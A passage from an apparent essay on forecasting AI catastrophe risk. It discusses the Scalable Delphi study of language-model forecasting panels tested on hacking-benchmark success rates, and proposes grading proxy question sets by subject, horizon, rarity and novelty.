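The correction could be much larger for someone who expects most of the danger after the deadline. The sceptics in Karger's project gave 0.1% by 2100 but 30% to their broader set of disasters over a thousand years. If they came to expect those disasters several decades earlier, their figure for 2100 could be many times higher.

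The conditional estimates may also be wrong, and it is unclear in which direction. Rapid progress raises the risk by leaving researchers less time to make AI safe, but it may also lower the risk by causing alarming accidents early enough for governments to act. High test scores may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice, as its small economic effects so far suggest. A forecaster who has repeatedly been surprised by AI progress has good reason to expect faster progress than she did before, but her record alone isn't enough for her to work out whether to raise her estimate of catastrophe, or by how much.

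### Panels of models with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, try to test language models' risk estimates more directly. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with a language model playing five specialists.

The study checked the panels against known answers using three sets of hacking tasks on which other researchers had measured AI agents' success rates. Each time, the panel estimated one hidden result from the rest. In one set, Cybench, the panel saw the names and success rates of 19 agents and estimated the rate of the twentieth. This check used a single round, so it tested the average of the specialists' first estimates, not the revision process.

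The expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and up to 4.5 for three open models. These figures understate how far off individual estimates were, because estimates that are too high and too low cancel out when they fall in the same group. The average error on a single result was 4.5 to 6.1 points for the two leading models, still much smaller than the 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents.

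The panels' estimates depended heavily on information identifying the agents. With the names and task descriptions removed, the correlation between estimates and results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Guessing the average of the visible results automatically produces a negative correlation, because hiding a high result lowers the average of the rest. Some of the information the panels relied on could have been memorized in training, since an early version of Cybench came out before the two leading models' training cutoffs.

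Estimating a hidden success rate differs greatly from estimating the chance of catastrophe. The panel estimates a missing entry in a table whose other entries show how similar agents did on the same tasks, while a forecaster of extinction has no comparable results to work from. The hidden result also already exists, so the panel doesn't have to predict how technology or governments will change. Finally, an average error of 5 percentage points is ten times as large as an extinction estimate of 0.5%.

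Two other findings suggest that accuracy would decline on harder questions. On CyberGym, another of the three sets, calibration was worst when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. The specialists also gave a plausible range with each estimate, but these ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set.

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels questions from three studies of human experts, on malware, ransomware and melting ice sheets. The models agreed with the experts on most quantities and differed most on long-range projections and on counts with no upper limit. Lorenz and Fritz describe accuracy on known answers as necessary for trusting an estimate, but a model that meets this condition could still give untrustworthy estimates on other questions.

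### Grading a proxy

A set of questions with known answers that stands in for an existential-risk question is a proxy. One way to judge a proxy is to grade it from 0 to 2 on four kinds of closeness to the question of interest:

- *Subject.* 2 if the outcome is a smaller version of the same harm, 1 if it involves the same technology without the harm, 0 otherwise.
- *Horizon.* 2 if the forecasts look at least half as far ahead, 1 if at least a tenth as far, 0 if less.
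- *Rarity.* 2 if the typical probability is within a factor of two of the estimate under test, 1 if within a factor of ten, 0 otherwise.
- *Novelty.* 2 if nothing similar had happened before, 1 if there were a few precedents, 0 if there were many.

The lowest grade should count rather than the total, because skill has to carry over despite all four differences. A perfect match in subject doesn't make up for a deadline that is a hundred times too short.

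One example is AIRO's forecast of a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050, which is 24 years away. The three proxies graded in the table are KalshiBench, the AI questions from the 2022 tournament, and the hidden success rates in *Scalable Delphi*.

| | KalshiBench | AI milestones, 2022–2025 | Hidden success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0 (mostly sports, politics, entertainment and companies) | 1 (AI progress) | 1 (AI hacking) |
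| Horizon | 0 (weeks or months) | 1 (about three years) | 0 (already measured) |
| Rarity | 1 (about 40% of events happened) | 2 (superforecasters' average was 9.7%) | 1 (rates differ by tens of points) |
| Novelty | 0 (many precedents) | 1 (some earlier test scores) | 0 (about 20 similar agents) |
| Lowest grade | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the three proxies, forecasts of AI milestones two or three years ahead are the closest to extinction questions, and superforecasters did badly on them. Most of the tests that make language models look skilled or well calibrated use the other two proxies. A developer who wants to show that a model's 6% estimate is credible should therefore start with its record on AI milestones, but few models have stayed in use long enough to build one.

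The thresholds are arbitrary, and the grades depend on the question. For AIRO's 0.47% by the end of 2030, the milestones' three-year horizon would get a 2, because the deadline is only four years away. But their typical probability is about twenty times AIRO's, so their grade for rarity would fall to 0, and so would their lowest grade.

A better proxy for the 2050 forecast would be a set of questions about AI accidents that do serious damage within three years, each with a probability of around 5%. The set would score 2 on both subject and rarity, at least 1 on novelty, and still only 1 on horizon. Raising the horizon score to 2 would mean waiting twelve years for the answers.
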